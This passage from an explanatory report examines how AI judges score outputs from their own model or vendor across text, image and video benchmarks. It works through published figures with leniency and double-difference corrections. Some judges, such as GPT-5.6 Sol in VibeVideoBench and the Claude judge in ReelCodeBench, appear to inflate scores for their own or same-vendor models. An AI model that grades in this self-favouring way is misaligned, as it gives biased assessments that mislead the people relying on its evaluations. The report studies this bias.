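The study also tested whether familiarity could explain the bias. Awuni and colleagues recorded the probabilities the judge assigned to the tokens in the first 400 characters of each answer. A typical token had a probability of about 50% if the answer came from the judge's own family and about 25% if it didn't. In a regression that controlled for ability, style and length, a shared family multiplied the odds of support by about 1.35 (a coefficient of 0.299). Adding the token probabilities to the regression cut the coefficient by 61%, to 0.116, an odds multiplier of about 1.12.

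Much of the family preference is therefore associated with familiarity, but the 61% does not measure how much of it familiarity causes. Another factor could both make an answer more predictable to the judge and lead the judge to favor it. Adding a variable to this kind of regression can also change the coefficients, even if that variable explains none of the effect.

These results cover only English text and open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so 6.7 points is not an estimate for video. The column-wise shortcut also doesn't work for most video benchmarks, which need both subtractions because they use 1–5 scores or pass/fail verdicts. With such scores, a judge can be lenient with every system, which makes the column-wise lift a multiple of a + γ. This is why Alibaba's judge showed a bonus of 0.75 in the made-up table.

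### A "self-critical" judge that was only strict

Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, tested judges and image generators from the same companies. They took 40 daytime photos from car-mounted cameras and used six editing tools to add fog, rain, snow or darkness. Four of the tools were generative AI models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, and the other two were libraries of fixed image-processing rules. Three judges, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted or rejected each edited photo.

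The Gemini judge was strict with every tool. It accepted 43.8% of all edited images, compared with 75.9% for Claude and 72.2% for GPT-4o, which put it 20.2 points below the three-judge average of 64.0%. It accepted 65.0% of the rain images made by Google's editor, 21.7 points below the three-judge average of 86.7%. Ruck and colleagues saw a pattern of self-criticism in such gaps, but subtracting the judge's overall strictness from the rain gap leaves only 1.5 points.

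The same calculation for all the images from Google's editor gives:

| Added condition | Accepted by the Gemini judge | Three-judge average | Gap, points | Gap without the judge's strictness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 65.0% | 86.7% | −21.7 | −1.5 |
| Snow | 65.0% | 85.8% | −20.8 | −0.6 |
| Fog | 80.0% | 92.4% | −12.4 | +7.8 |
| Night | 87.5% | 95.8% | −8.3 | +11.9 |
| All four | 74.4% | 90.2% | −15.8 | +4.4 |

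The Gemini judge no longer seems harsher on Google's images. It would be just as hasty to conclude that it favours them, even though it seems to for fog and night, because each condition has only 40 images. The 95% interval for its acceptance of the rain images runs from 50% to 80%.

The positive numbers also have a simpler explanation, a ceiling effect. Claude and GPT-4o together accepted about 30 points more than the Gemini judge across all images. To keep that lead, they would have had to accept about 105% of the Google editor's images and 115% of those from Alibaba's editor, Qwen Image Edit Plus. Their lead must shrink on good images, whoever made them. The results for all six tools fit this pattern:

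| Editing tool | Accepted by the Gemini judge | Accepted by Claude and GPT-4o | Gemini judge's gap from the panel without its strictness, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 85.0% | 99.7% | +10.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.4% | 98.1% | +4.4 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 62.5% | 97.5% | −3.1 |
| Flux Kontext | 38.1% | 74.8% | −4.3 |
| imgaug (fixed rules) | 1.3% | 38.9% | −4.8 |
| albumentations (fixed rules) | 1.3% | 35.6% | −2.7 |

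The Gemini judge's +4.4 surplus for Google's editor is not a sign of favouritism, because Qwen's surplus is larger and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, made none of the judges.

Switching from percentages to odds, the number of acceptances per rejection, doesn't solve the problem. Odds have no upper limit, but near 100% they depend on a handful of verdicts. Claude and GPT-4o rejected a single Qwen image in about 320 verdicts. Switching to odds can even reverse the result. The Gemini judge's acceptance rate was 23.7 percentage points below the other two judges' on Google's images and 14.7 points below on Qwen's, which suggests that it was harder on Google. But the other two judges' odds of accepting an image were about 18 times Gemini's for Google's images and more than 50 times Gemini's for Qwen's, which suggests that it was harder on Qwen. A benchmark needs harder prompts or a finer scoring scale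 to settle such a case.

The published figures for GPT-4o conflict. Ruck and colleagues report that it accepted 86.3% of OpenAI's images, averaged over the four conditions, and that the panel accepted 85.8%, and they conclude that it showed no favouritism. But GPT-4o was 8.2 points more lenient than the panel, so subtracting its leniency would leave it about 8 points too hard on OpenAI.

But the 86.3% for GPT-4o is inconsistent with the paper's other figures. Claude and GPT-4o accepted 97.5% of OpenAI's images on average, so Claude would have had to accept more than 108%. The number of rejections supports the 97.5%. The three judges rejected OpenAI's images 68 times, and 60 of those rejections were Gemini's. Claude and GPT-4o made the other eight, so GPT-4o accepted at least 95% of the 160 images. With these figures, the remaining gap is between +1 and +6 points, which can't be interpreted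 because the acceptance rates are too close to 100%.

Ruck and colleagues also repeated the ranking without same-company verdicts, and the order of the tools stayed the same. This supports the ranking but does not rule out a bias too small to change the order.

A judge's leniency also depends on the type of image it scores. On real photos of bad weather, the Gemini judge was the most lenient of the three, accepting 99.4%, compared with 96.9% for Claude and 91.9% for GPT-4o. Using a leniency estimate from real photos to correct its verdicts on AI-edited images would have increased the error. For generated video, the estimate should come from other generated clips of similar quality.

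### Neutral systems as a baseline

The additive model estimates a judge's leniency from all systems, including those made by the other judges' vendors. If those judges also favour their own vendors' systems, their bias affects the baseline. Using only neutral systems, meaning those not made by any judge's vendor, as the baseline avoids this.

Liu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionBench*, did this for text conversations with AI companions. They had 28 models talk with 500 simulated users in Chinese and in English. Judges from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI scored conversations from 1 to 10. For each conversation that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored, Liu and colleagues subtracted the average score of the other judges. Because all the scores concern the same conversation, its quality cancels out. They then compared the average gap for OpenAI's models with the average gap for neutral ones:

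double difference = (GPT-5.1 − other judges, on OpenAI's models) − (GPT-5.1 − other judges, on neutral models)

| Language | Gap on OpenAI's models | Gap on neutral models | Double difference | Double difference without GPT-5.1's own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +0.016 | −0.263 | +0.279 | +0.263 |
| English | +0.147 | −0.062 | +0.209 | +0.169 |

In the Chinese result, GPT-5.1 favored OpenAI's models even though it gave them almost the same scores as the other judges did. It was about a quarter of a point stricter than those judges on neutral models, but not on OpenAI's. Most of this advantage remains when GPT-5.1's own conversations are left out, so it isn't just self-preference.

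The method assumes that the judges differ only by a constant. If GPT-5.1 spread its scores more widely than the others, it would score strong models relatively high and weak models relatively low. This would appear as bias in the double difference whenever OpenAI's models were stronger than the neutral ones. It can't explain much here, because the five OpenAI models average 7.56 in the benchmark's final English scores and the 17 neutral models average 7.37. GPT-5.1 may still prefer a conversational style that OpenAI's models share, and the figures cover only this one judge.

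Liu and colleagues also show that dropping each judge's scores for its own vendor, a common precaution against bias, can distort a ranking when judges differ in strictness. In English, Claude Opus 4.8 was the strictest judge, with scores almost a point below DeepSeek's. With its own scores dropped, Claude was scored only by the two more lenient judges and averaged 8.43. GPT-5.5 was still scored by the strict Claude judge, but not by the GPT judge, and averaged 8.30. Correcting for each judge's leniency reversed the order, with GPT-5.5 at 8.29 and Claude at 8.20.

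### Eleven vision-language models judging one another

The table method is more reliable with more judges, because each judge has less influence on the averages. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) had eleven open-weight vision-language models answer questions about images. All eleven then graded every answer against a reference, which produced 1.74 million verdicts. They graded text about images, not generated images or video.

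Sai Teja and colleagues calculated the interaction for all 121 cells. It was positive in all eleven cells where a model graded itself, averaging 2.6 percentage points. The subtraction removes a small part of this effect. With eleven judges, multiplying by 11/10 corrects for that and gives about 2.9 points.

Much of that average comes from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest of the eleven models, which had a surplus of 12.9 points. The other ten averaged about 1.6, and Ministral-3-8B had the smallest surplus, at 0.5. Part of the 12.9 could be another ceiling effect, because a lenient judge can raise a weak model's pass rate more than a strong model's. If Qwen2.5-VL-3B is a lenient judge, its own cell would have a surplus even without self-preference.

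The table provides little evidence of vendor bias either way, because eight of the eleven models are Qwen models from Alibaba. If Qwen judges favoured all Qwen models, most of the bonus would end up in the row and column averages and look like leniency or quality. A panel meant to measure vendor bias needs judges from many companies.

Judges varied far more in leniency than in self-preference. The most lenient judge accepted 72.0% of answers and the strictest 40.4%. The models' accuracy, averaged over the judges, ranged from 33.4% to 62.9%, so the choice of judge affected a score about as much as the choice of model. In CompanionBench, the spread in leniency was 0.61 points in Chinese and 0.95 in English, also well above the measured bias. Even a modest error in the leniency estimate can therefore make an unbiased judge look biased or hide a real bias.

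Video judges also differ by more than a constant. In the study by Cao and colleagues, fitting the physics categories to each judge raised the correlation with human ratings. Adding a constant to the scores can't change that correlation, so the judges must also differ in what they assess well. These differences remain in the interaction after the leniency correction, and some will fall in own-vendor cells by chance.

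### Human ratings as an anchor

Every method so far compares models with other models. If all the judges overrate Veo by the same amount, Veo's column average rises and the error looks like higher quality. Human ratings give an estimate of quality that doesn't depend on the judges.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, built such ratings into a regression:

judge's score = constant + leniency + β × human score + self-bias + family bias + adjustment for the quality rated + error

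The self-bias term applies only when the judge scores its own output, and the family term only when it scores another model from its family. The slope β describes how closely the judge's scores follow the human scores. In one illustration, β is 0.8 and self-bias is 0.25, so if people give two outputs 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to the other model's output and 0.65 to its own. For video, a single same-vendor term could replace the self-bias and family terms.

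The regression covered 5,364 text outputs from nine language models, which also served as the judges. Three trained people rated each output on six qualities, such as completeness and helpfulness. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs higher than the human ratings justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own outputs lower. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured other models from their own families. Self-bias varies in direction as well as size, and a single average over many judges can hide this.

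Human ratings also contain errors. The average agreement between the three raters was only 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although all three agreed 81% of the time. Alpha can be low despite frequent agreement when most outputs get high marks. Random errors in the human scores make the estimated slope β too small, so the bias estimate includes some of the real difference in quality. Suppose a vendor's videos are truly 0.5 points better and the true slope is 0.8, but noisy ratings reduce the estimated slope to 0.4. The bias estimate will then be 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.2 points too high.

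In the human check by Awuni and colleagues, people compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. The two raters whose labels the study kept agreed on 266 pairs. On the 248 of these that matched the judges' data, adding the human verdict to the regression changed the same-family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382. This suggests that quality doesn't explain the family preference, but the same concern applies here, because two raters who agree on only two thirds of pairs may have missed smaller differences in quality.

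A simpler calculation subtracts the human score from the judge's score for each video, then averages these residuals by system. The overall average measures the judge's leniency relative to people. Same-vendor bias would appear as a higher average for systems from the judge's own vendor than for other systems.

This version assumes that the judge and the human raters use the scale the same way. If people give a weak system 2 and a strong one 4, while the judge gives them 2.5 and 3.5, the residuals are +0.5 and −0.5. The judge seems to favour the weak system, although it has only compressed the scale. Estimating β corrects for this, as long as the human ratings are reliable enough.

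Many video benchmarks already collect the data needed to validate their judge. *LogiShot* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generated shots follow logically from earlier ones. It used a VLM judge to score anonymised videos from four methods and compared the scores with human ratings on 150 cases. For logical correctness, the weighted kappa was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count more than small ones. A pooled figure like this could hide a small bonus for one method, so the direct check is to average the residuals separately for each method.

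A small bias is difficult to detect with so few ratings. If the 150 cases were spread evenly over the four methods, each would have about 37. If the difference between judge and human has a standard deviation of 0.8 across videos on a 1–5 scale, detecting a bias of 0.1 points between two systems at two standard errors would take about 500 rated videos from each.

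## The panel test on videos that agents make with code

VibeVideoBench (October 2026) contains the most direct test so far of same-vendor bias on video. Diao and colleagues had three judge panels score the same code-made videos and measured how each panel rated its own model. Each panel also scored another model from its own vendor, so the results help distinguish self-preference from a bias towards all of the vendor's models.

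### How the agents worked and the panels scored

The benchmark has 239 tasks, including data stories, games and classroom lessons, with target lengths between 8 seconds and 15 minutes. For each task, an agent gets a written specification and has one hour in a fresh computing environment to produce a finished video, with sound if the task requires it. The agent has rendering software and a text-to-speech tool, but no image or video generator.

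The test covered nine agent systems, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and one each from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Each model ran in its vendor's coding tool, so the scores reflect the model and the tool together. The 2,151 runs produced 1,927 playable videos.

Programs checked technical requirements such as resolution and length. The panels answered about 54 pass/fail questions per task, such as whether Mario grows after touching the mushroom in a video of a Super Mario level. They also gave scores from 1 to 5 for visual quality, aesthetics, content logic, timing and motion, and audio.

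The first panel, J1, is Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and J2 is Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both processed the full video with sound. In J3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged the picture from 24 to 300 still frames, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash judged the sound.

The judges never received the system's name, code or notes. They could still have noticed its style, because the agents had different drawing habits. The two Claude agents and Gemini 4 Argon most often used cairo, a vector graphics library, while GPT-5.6 Sol built 55% of its videos with Python image tools.

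The panels differed in strictness. On the same videos, J1's marks averaged 0.41 points below those of the other two panels, while J2's averaged 0.19 above and J3's 0.22 above. They also used the scale differently. 70% of J2's marks were 4s, and the systems it scored highest and lowest were only 0.46 points apart on delivered videos, compared with 0.89 for J1 and 0.65 for J3.

### The relative score, worked out for one cell

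To remove strictness and quality, Diao and colleagues calculated a relative score. They took a panel's average for a system, subtracted the panel's average for all videos, and compared the result with the same difference for the other two panels:

c(j, s) = panel j's average for system s − panel j's average for all videos

relative score(j, s) = c(j, s) − average of c for the other two panels

With three panels, this score is 3/2 times the interaction from the additive model. A positive score means the panel places the system higher than the other panels do. The calculation uses only the four visual marks, so J3's scores come from GPT-5.6 Sol alone. It covers the 1,886 videos for which all three panels gave all four marks.

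The published averages for all 1,927 playable videos are enough to check one cell by hand. For the videos by Gemini 3.8 Flash, they give:

| Panel | Average for Gemini 3.8 Flash | Average for all videos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 3.018 | 3.640 | −0.622 |
| J2 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 3.653 | 4.027 | −0.374 |
| J3 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 3.543 | 3.986 | −0.443 |

The differences for J1 and J3 average −0.533, so J2's relative score for its own model is −0.374 + 0.533 = +0.159, which matches the published +0.16. The score is positive even though J2 gave its own model the lowest average of all nine systems, because the other panels placed that model even further below their averages.

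### Own model, same vendor and no tie

The relative scores for all nine systems are:

| System | J1 (Gemini 4 Argon) | J2 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | J3 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.21 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.18 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.17 | −0.23 | +0.06 (same vendor) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.03 (own model) | +0.01 (same vendor) | −0.03 |
| Kimi K3 | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.05 |
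| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | −0.03 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −0.16 | +0.13 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.22 (same vendor) | +0.16 (own model) | +0.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.32 | +0.12 | +0.20 (own model) |

J2 and J3 both placed their own model higher than the other panels did. The 95% intervals are 0.09 to 0.23 for J2 and 0.12 to 0.27 for J3, so chance differences between videos are unlikely to explain this. J1 showed no clear preference for its own model, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.10.

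The preference largely disappears for the other model from the same vendor. J3's preference for GPT-6 Astra was +0.06 (interval −0.02 to 0.13), and J2's for Gemini 4 Argon was +0.01. J1 scored Gemini 3.8 Flash clearly lower than the other panels did.

Diao and colleagues also compared each judge's scores for its own model family with its scores for the other systems. The result was −0.12 for J1, +0.11 for J2 and +0.16 for J3. These figures include the judge's own model, which accounts for most of the positive result for J2 and J3. The data therefore fit self-preference in those two judges better than a preference for all of their vendors' models. The data don't rule out a preference shared by J1 and J2, because both are Google models and each makes up half of the other's baseline.

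*K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientific requests rather than video, gives another reason for caution about GPT-5.6 Sol. As a judge, Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna second of nine models, while the other two judges ranked Luna fourth. Luna belongs to the same generation as Sol, and Astra to a newer one, so Sol may favour only models from its own generation.

Differences of this size are also common where judge and system share no vendor. Six of the 21 such cells in the table are at least 0.16 points from zero. J1 favoured Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.21 points and GPT-6 Astra by 0.17, although neither came from Google. J2 marked Astra down by 0.23. The own-model cells therefore can't be identified by their size alone.

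### How much of the surplus is self-preference?

The three relative scores for a system always add to zero, apart from rounding, so if one panel is unusually harsh on it, the other two will seem to favour it. J1's −0.32 for GPT-5.6 Sol would by itself give J2 and J3 +0.16 each.

Most of the surplus for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from the gap with J1. Relative to each judge's overall average, J3 placed GPT-5.6 Sol 0.02 points below, J2 placed it 0.06 below, and J1 placed it 0.35 below. J3, OpenAI's judge, therefore placed its own vendor's model only about 0.05 points higher than J2, which has no tie to OpenAI. Likewise, J2 placed Gemini 3.8 Flash only 0.07 points higher than J3 did, but 0.25 higher than J1 did.

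J1 spreads its scores the most, which gives weak systems even lower scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were the two weakest systems in the human comparison. J2 also gave positive relative scores to other weak systems, +0.13 for GLM-5.3-Flash and +0.12 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the +0.16 for its own model is only slightly higher. Diao and colleagues likewise attribute part of that score to J2's general leniency towards weaker systems.

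The case for self-preference is stronger for J3, which gave its own model a surplus of +0.20 but GLM-5.3-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash only +0.03 and +0.05. The published averages don't support the alternative explanation that J3, working from still frames, missed jerky motion that the other judges noticed in the full videos. J3's surplus for its own model is about as large for visual quality (+0.23) as for timing and motion (+0.21).

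Human preferences also suggest that the two surpluses differ. People chose GPT-5.6 Sol's videos 16 percentage points less often than the judges did, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 11 points more often. J3's surplus therefore moves its score away from human opinion, while J2's moves its score closer to it. This isn't conclusive, because people judged the whole video, including any sound, and the relative score covers only the picture. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 213 playable videos, 48 had no audio track.

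### What happens to the ranking

The main leaderboard averages the three panels' scores and counts a missing video as zero. GPT-6 Astra leads with 4.109, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 4.074. At the bottom are Gemini 3.8 Flash with 2.798 and GLM-5.3-Flash with 2.790.

Diao and colleagues first dropped each panel's scores for its own model, which changed only the last two places in the ranking. Without J2, Gemini 3.8 Flash falls to 2.713, below GLM-5.3-Flash, but the two were already statistically tied.

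They then dropped every panel from the system's own family, which left only J3 to score the Gemini agents, and J1 and J2 to score the GPT agents. The other systems kept all three panels. Without a correction for leniency, Opus overtakes Astra, because Astra loses the lenient J3's scores and drops to about 4.02. Liu and colleagues found the same distortion when they dropped own-vendor scores in their test of AI companions.

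To correct for it, Diao and colleagues shifted J1's scores up by 0.27, J2's down by 0.13 and J3's down by 0.14. Astra's score is then about 4.09, and the original order returns. Its lead over Opus shrinks from 0.034 to 0.018, and it comes out ahead in 74% of random resamples of the tasks.

Even this corrected lead depends partly on OpenAI's judge, J3, because it still scores Opus. J1 scores Astra 0.031 points higher than Opus, J2 scores Opus 0.042 higher, and J3 scores Astra 0.113 higher. If only J1 and J2, which have no connection to either vendor, score both systems, Opus leads by about 0.005, which is a tie. People couldn't reliably separate the two systems either. Their Elo ratings, calculated from wins and losses, put Astra at 1242 and Opus at 1203, and Astra led in 69% of resamples.

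### Judge noise and agreement with people

In a separate experiment, Diao and colleagues re-encoded 30 delivered videos without adding any defect and had J1 score them again. The new scores were 0.12 points higher on average, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.22. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two individual videos therefore means little.

Each own-model surplus is an average over about 200 videos, so random errors mostly cancel out, and the published intervals already allow for them. A consistent response to encoding would remain in the average. If the judges react differently to the file settings that an agent tends to use, a relative score could shift even if no judge prefers a vendor. The experiment can't test this explanation because it covered only J1.

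In the same experiment, defects such as black frames, heavy blur or a frozen picture lowered J1's most closely related mark by 1.5 to 1.9 points, roughly ten times the own-model surpluses. But J1's responses never mentioned a sound delay of half a second or even one and a half seconds, and they often praised the synchronisation of these videos.

Human annotators watched two videos for the same task side by side, without knowing which systems made them, and chose the better one. The average of the three panels ranked the nine systems almost exactly as the annotators did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was also 0.98 for J1 alone, but 0.90 for J3 and 0.80 for J2.

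Agreement on individual pairs was much lower, at 73.3%. It rose to 86% when the panels' average scores were at least 0.5 points apart and fell to 63% when the gap was below 0.2. If J3 adds 0.20 points to its own model's videos, the three-panel average rises by only 0.07, compared with the full 0.20 if J3 were the only judge. A rise of 0.07 is enough to change the verdict on close pairs but few others.

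### Consistency checks in Code2Video-Compass

Code2Video-Compass has such a design. Its only scoring judge is Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same model as J2. Chen and colleagues tested the judge on outputs from six models but didn't test whether it favoured outputs from its own vendor's models.

Gemini scored 300 outputs three times each, and its scores hardly changed between runs. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro then scored 200 of the outputs. Agreement among the three judges, measured by Cronbach's alpha (where 1 is perfect), was 0.943 for following instructions and 0.897 for overall quality. For overall quality, the correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.734 to 0.815.

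A small vendor bonus would recur in every repeated run and hardly change the correlations. If a judge added 0.2 points to one sixth of the outputs, and its scores otherwise had a standard deviation of one point, its correlation with human ratings of overall quality would fall only from 0.783 to about 0.781. Qwen3.8-Max and MiMo-V2.6-Pro also compete in the benchmark, so each may have its own bonus.

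Gemini's low marks for its own videos don't settle the question either. Chen and colleagues score failed outputs as zero, and without these zeros Gemini 3.8 Flash averages about 3.52 for overall quality, 16th of the 18 models. But J2 also placed this model last in VibeVideoBench and still showed a surplus. If the same 0.16-point surplus were present here, subtracting it would move the model from eighth to tenth for overall quality with failed outputs included.

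### A Claude judge in ReelCodeBench

VibeVideoBench has no judge from Anthropic, but another benchmark of videos made with code does. In *ReelCodeBench*, Kwan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models frames from 420 motion-graphics videos. The models had to rebuild each video as a web page and then edit their own programs on request, for example to recolour a shape or delay its entrance.

In ReelCodeBench, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored the results from 0 to 100. They also judged CodingVBench, but nearly every code-made video passed there, so a same-vendor bonus would have been very hard to detect. Average scores in ReelCodeBench range from about 24 to 73, so a bonus would be visible.

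Kwan and colleagues didn't test for vendor bias, but they published each judge's average for every model. That is enough to calculate double differences with eight neutral systems as the baseline. The table shows how many points more the Claude judge gave than the GPT judge:

| Vendor of the evaluated models | Rebuilding the video | Editing it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (5 models) | 1.06 | 2.06 |
| Anthropic (3 models) | 4.27 | 4.80 |
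| Neither (8 models) | 2.83 | 1.71 |

Compared with the neutral systems, the Claude judge favoured Anthropic's models by 1.4 points for rebuilding and 3.1 for editing. The GPT judge favoured OpenAI's models by 1.8 points for rebuilding but not for editing (−0.35). As a share of the scale, the largest of these values is slightly smaller than the own-model surpluses in VibeVideoBench, where 0.16 points is 4% of the range from 1 to 5.

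In editing, the Claude judge scored its own videos 4.5 points higher than the GPT judge did, Claude Opus 5.5's 4.3 points higher and Claude Haiku 5.5's 5.6 points higher. If this is bias, it extends to the vendor's other models. The GPT judge showed no sign of self-preference. In rebuilding, it scored its own videos 4.4 points lower than the Claude judge did, a larger gap than the neutral average of 2.83.

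Three Anthropic models are a small sample, and the gap between the judges varies widely among neutral systems. For editing by Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the Claude judge scored 5.0 points higher than the GPT judge, a larger gap than for two of the three Claude models. With only two judges, the gap on Claude's videos could also come from GPT-6.1 Sol giving lower scores for some feature of those videos.

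The comparison doesn't detect an advantage that both judges give to the same models. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the scoring questions and the editing requests, and both judges used them. If those questions happened to suit OpenAI's models, both judges would score those models higher and the double difference would stay the same.

The leaderboard averages the two judges' scores, which halves a bonus from either one. A 3.1-point bonus would still add 1.55 points, more than the 0.9 points by which Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6.1 Sol in editing.

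## What is known about video and image generators

There is less evidence on pixel generators than on code-made video. The available studies of Veo, Sora and Wan were not designed to measure same-vendor bias, but some of them publish enough scores by judge and generator to calculate a double difference, and one lists such a bias as a possible explanation for its results.

### A Gemini judge scoring Veo

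The most useful data come from *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), a benchmark with 50 prompts and six generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 Fast. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored all 300 clips, answering up to 160 questions about each clip, ten on each of 16 qualities, with marks from 1 to 5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered the same questions for 20 of the prompts. Anthropic made none of the generators, so only Gemini scored clips from its own vendor's generator.

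| Generator | Gemini's average | Claude's average | Gap (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Fast (Google) | 4.28 | 3.25 | 1.03 |
| Kling 2.6 Pro | 4.21 | 3.21 | 1.00 |
| Wan 2.2 A14B | 4.09 | 3.17 | 0.92 |
| LTX-2 | 4.08 | 3.17 | 0.92 |
| Hunyuan 1.5 | 3.92 | 2.95 | 0.98 |
| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 3.74 | 2.97 | 0.78 |

Gemini scores every generator about a point higher than Claude does. The gap is 1.03 for Veo and averages 0.92 for the other five generators, a double difference of 0.11 in Veo's favour. This calculation removes the effects of overall leniency and video quality, but not differences in how the judges use the scale. Gemini's average scores span 0.54 points and Claude's span 0.30, so the gap is larger for strong generators than for weak ones, whoever made them. A straight line fitted to the other five generators predicts a Gemini score of about 4.21 for Veo, which Claude scores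 at 3.25. Veo's actual Gemini score is 0.07 above that line. Hunyuan is 0.10 above it and the small Wan model is 0.10 below, so Veo doesn't stand out.

As a second check, seven people compared clips in pairs without knowing which generator had made them, and cast 2,696 votes covering all 750 possible pairs. Inbasekar and colleagues turned these votes into ratings based on wins and losses, and did the same with the judges' scores by counting the higher-scoring clip in each pair as the winner. They added a third judge, Gemma 4, an open-weight model that Google also makes.

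| Rated by | Prompts | Veo's lead over the average of the other five | Range of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 137 | 216 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 50 | 182 | 354 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 50 | 136 | 262 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 20 | 207 | 317 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 222 | 337 |

Gemini does not seem to favour Veo, although it gave Veo a lead of 182 points, compared with 137 from people. Gemini's ratings are more spread out across all the generators, probably because an average of up to 160 answers is less noisy than one person's vote. If Veo's lead in the human ratings were scaled up in the same proportion as the range of the other five generators, it would be about 220 points, more than Gemini gave. Gemma gave Veo almost the same lead as people did. On the 20 prompts that Claude and Gemini both scored, Claude put Veo further ahead than Gemini did.

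None of these comparisons shows a clear preference for Veo, but they are too imprecise to detect a small one. The 95% interval for Gemini's rating of Veo runs from 1590 to 1728, and the Claude comparison covers only 120 clips. Even a small preference could affect which model ranks first, because Gemini's average score for Veo across all 50 prompts is only 0.05 points above its average for Kling.

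In the comparison with Claude, the double difference also can't detect an advantage that comes from the questions, which Gemini 3 Flash wrote for all three judges. ReelCodeBench has the same limitation. The human votes are a better check for this because people simply chose the clip they preferred.

### A Qwen judge scoring Wan

Alibaba makes both the Qwen judges and the Wan generators. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems, including Wan2.2 and Wan2.6, on scripts that specify the timing, camera position and transition for each of several shots. Qwen3.8-27B scored four of the eleven measures: physical plausibility, whether the scripted events appear, whether objects stay the same from shot to shot, and whether backgrounds do.

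Qwen's marks for Wan are mixed, though some look generous. Wan2.6 has the highest mark of all 14 systems for keeping objects consistent but comes tenth for physical plausibility, where the older Wan2.2 comes second. Comparing systems under a single judge also doesn't separate bias from quality.

To test whether the choice of judge mattered, Huang and colleagues had Doubao-Seed-2.1-lite, a ByteDance model, rescore all videos on the same four measures. The final ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.996. Only Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro, which had been 0.04 points apart, swapped places. Wan2.6 stayed fourth and Wan2.2 eleventh.

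That is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, because the four measures make up only about 35% of the final score and the other 65% did not change. A bonus of two points out of 100 on each of the four measures would raise a system's final score by only 0.7. Wan2.2 was 4.6 points ahead of the next system, so it would have kept its place even if a bonus several times that size were removed.

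Wan2.6's rank is more informative. It scored 71.1 points, less than 0.1 ahead of Veo 3.1 and less than 0.15 ahead of Sora 2 Pro. If Qwen had given it even half a point extra on each measure, a judge that otherwise agreed with Qwen would have ranked it sixth. Doubao still ranked it fourth, which counts slightly against a Qwen bonus. However, the two judges' marks for physical plausibility have a correlation of only 0.26 across individual videos, so ordinary disagreement could easily have hidden a change of a tenth of a point.

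Doubao isn't a neutral judge either, because its maker, ByteDance, also makes two of the other systems, Seedance 2.0 and Jimeng 3.0 Pro. Seedance 2.0 came first under both judges. The published results give correlations and rank changes for the second judge but no per-system scores, so readers can't calculate a double difference. With those scores, systems from other companies could serve as the baseline for both pairs.

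### A judge with no tie to either generator

A difference in how a judge scores two generators can look like vendor bias even when the judge's vendor made neither of them. In Liang and colleagues' study of Sora 2 and Veo 3, for example, the judge was Qwen3-Omni, from Alibaba. The table shows the judge's average score minus the average human score for each generator. The last column compares the two generators, and a positive number there means that the judge favoured Sora relative to the human scores.

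| Quality scored | Judge minus people, Sora 2 | Judge minus people, Veo 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | +0.15 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Audio quality | −0.26 | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Sound matches picture | +0.17 | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Sound matches prompt | −1.30 | −1.59 | +0.29 |
| Picture matches prompt | +0.08 | +0.27 | −0.18 |
| All three match | +0.71 | +0.65 | +0.06 |
| Timing of sound | +0.96 | +0.67 | +0.29 |
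| Look of the video | +0.81 | +0.42 | +0.39 |
| Appeal of the sound | +0.08 | −0.60 | +0.68 |

The judge favoured Sora on seven of the nine qualities, by 0.17 points on average. This gap is about as large as the own-model surpluses that Diao and colleagues found on video made with code. If OpenAI had made this judge, the result would look like a clear case of same-vendor bias.

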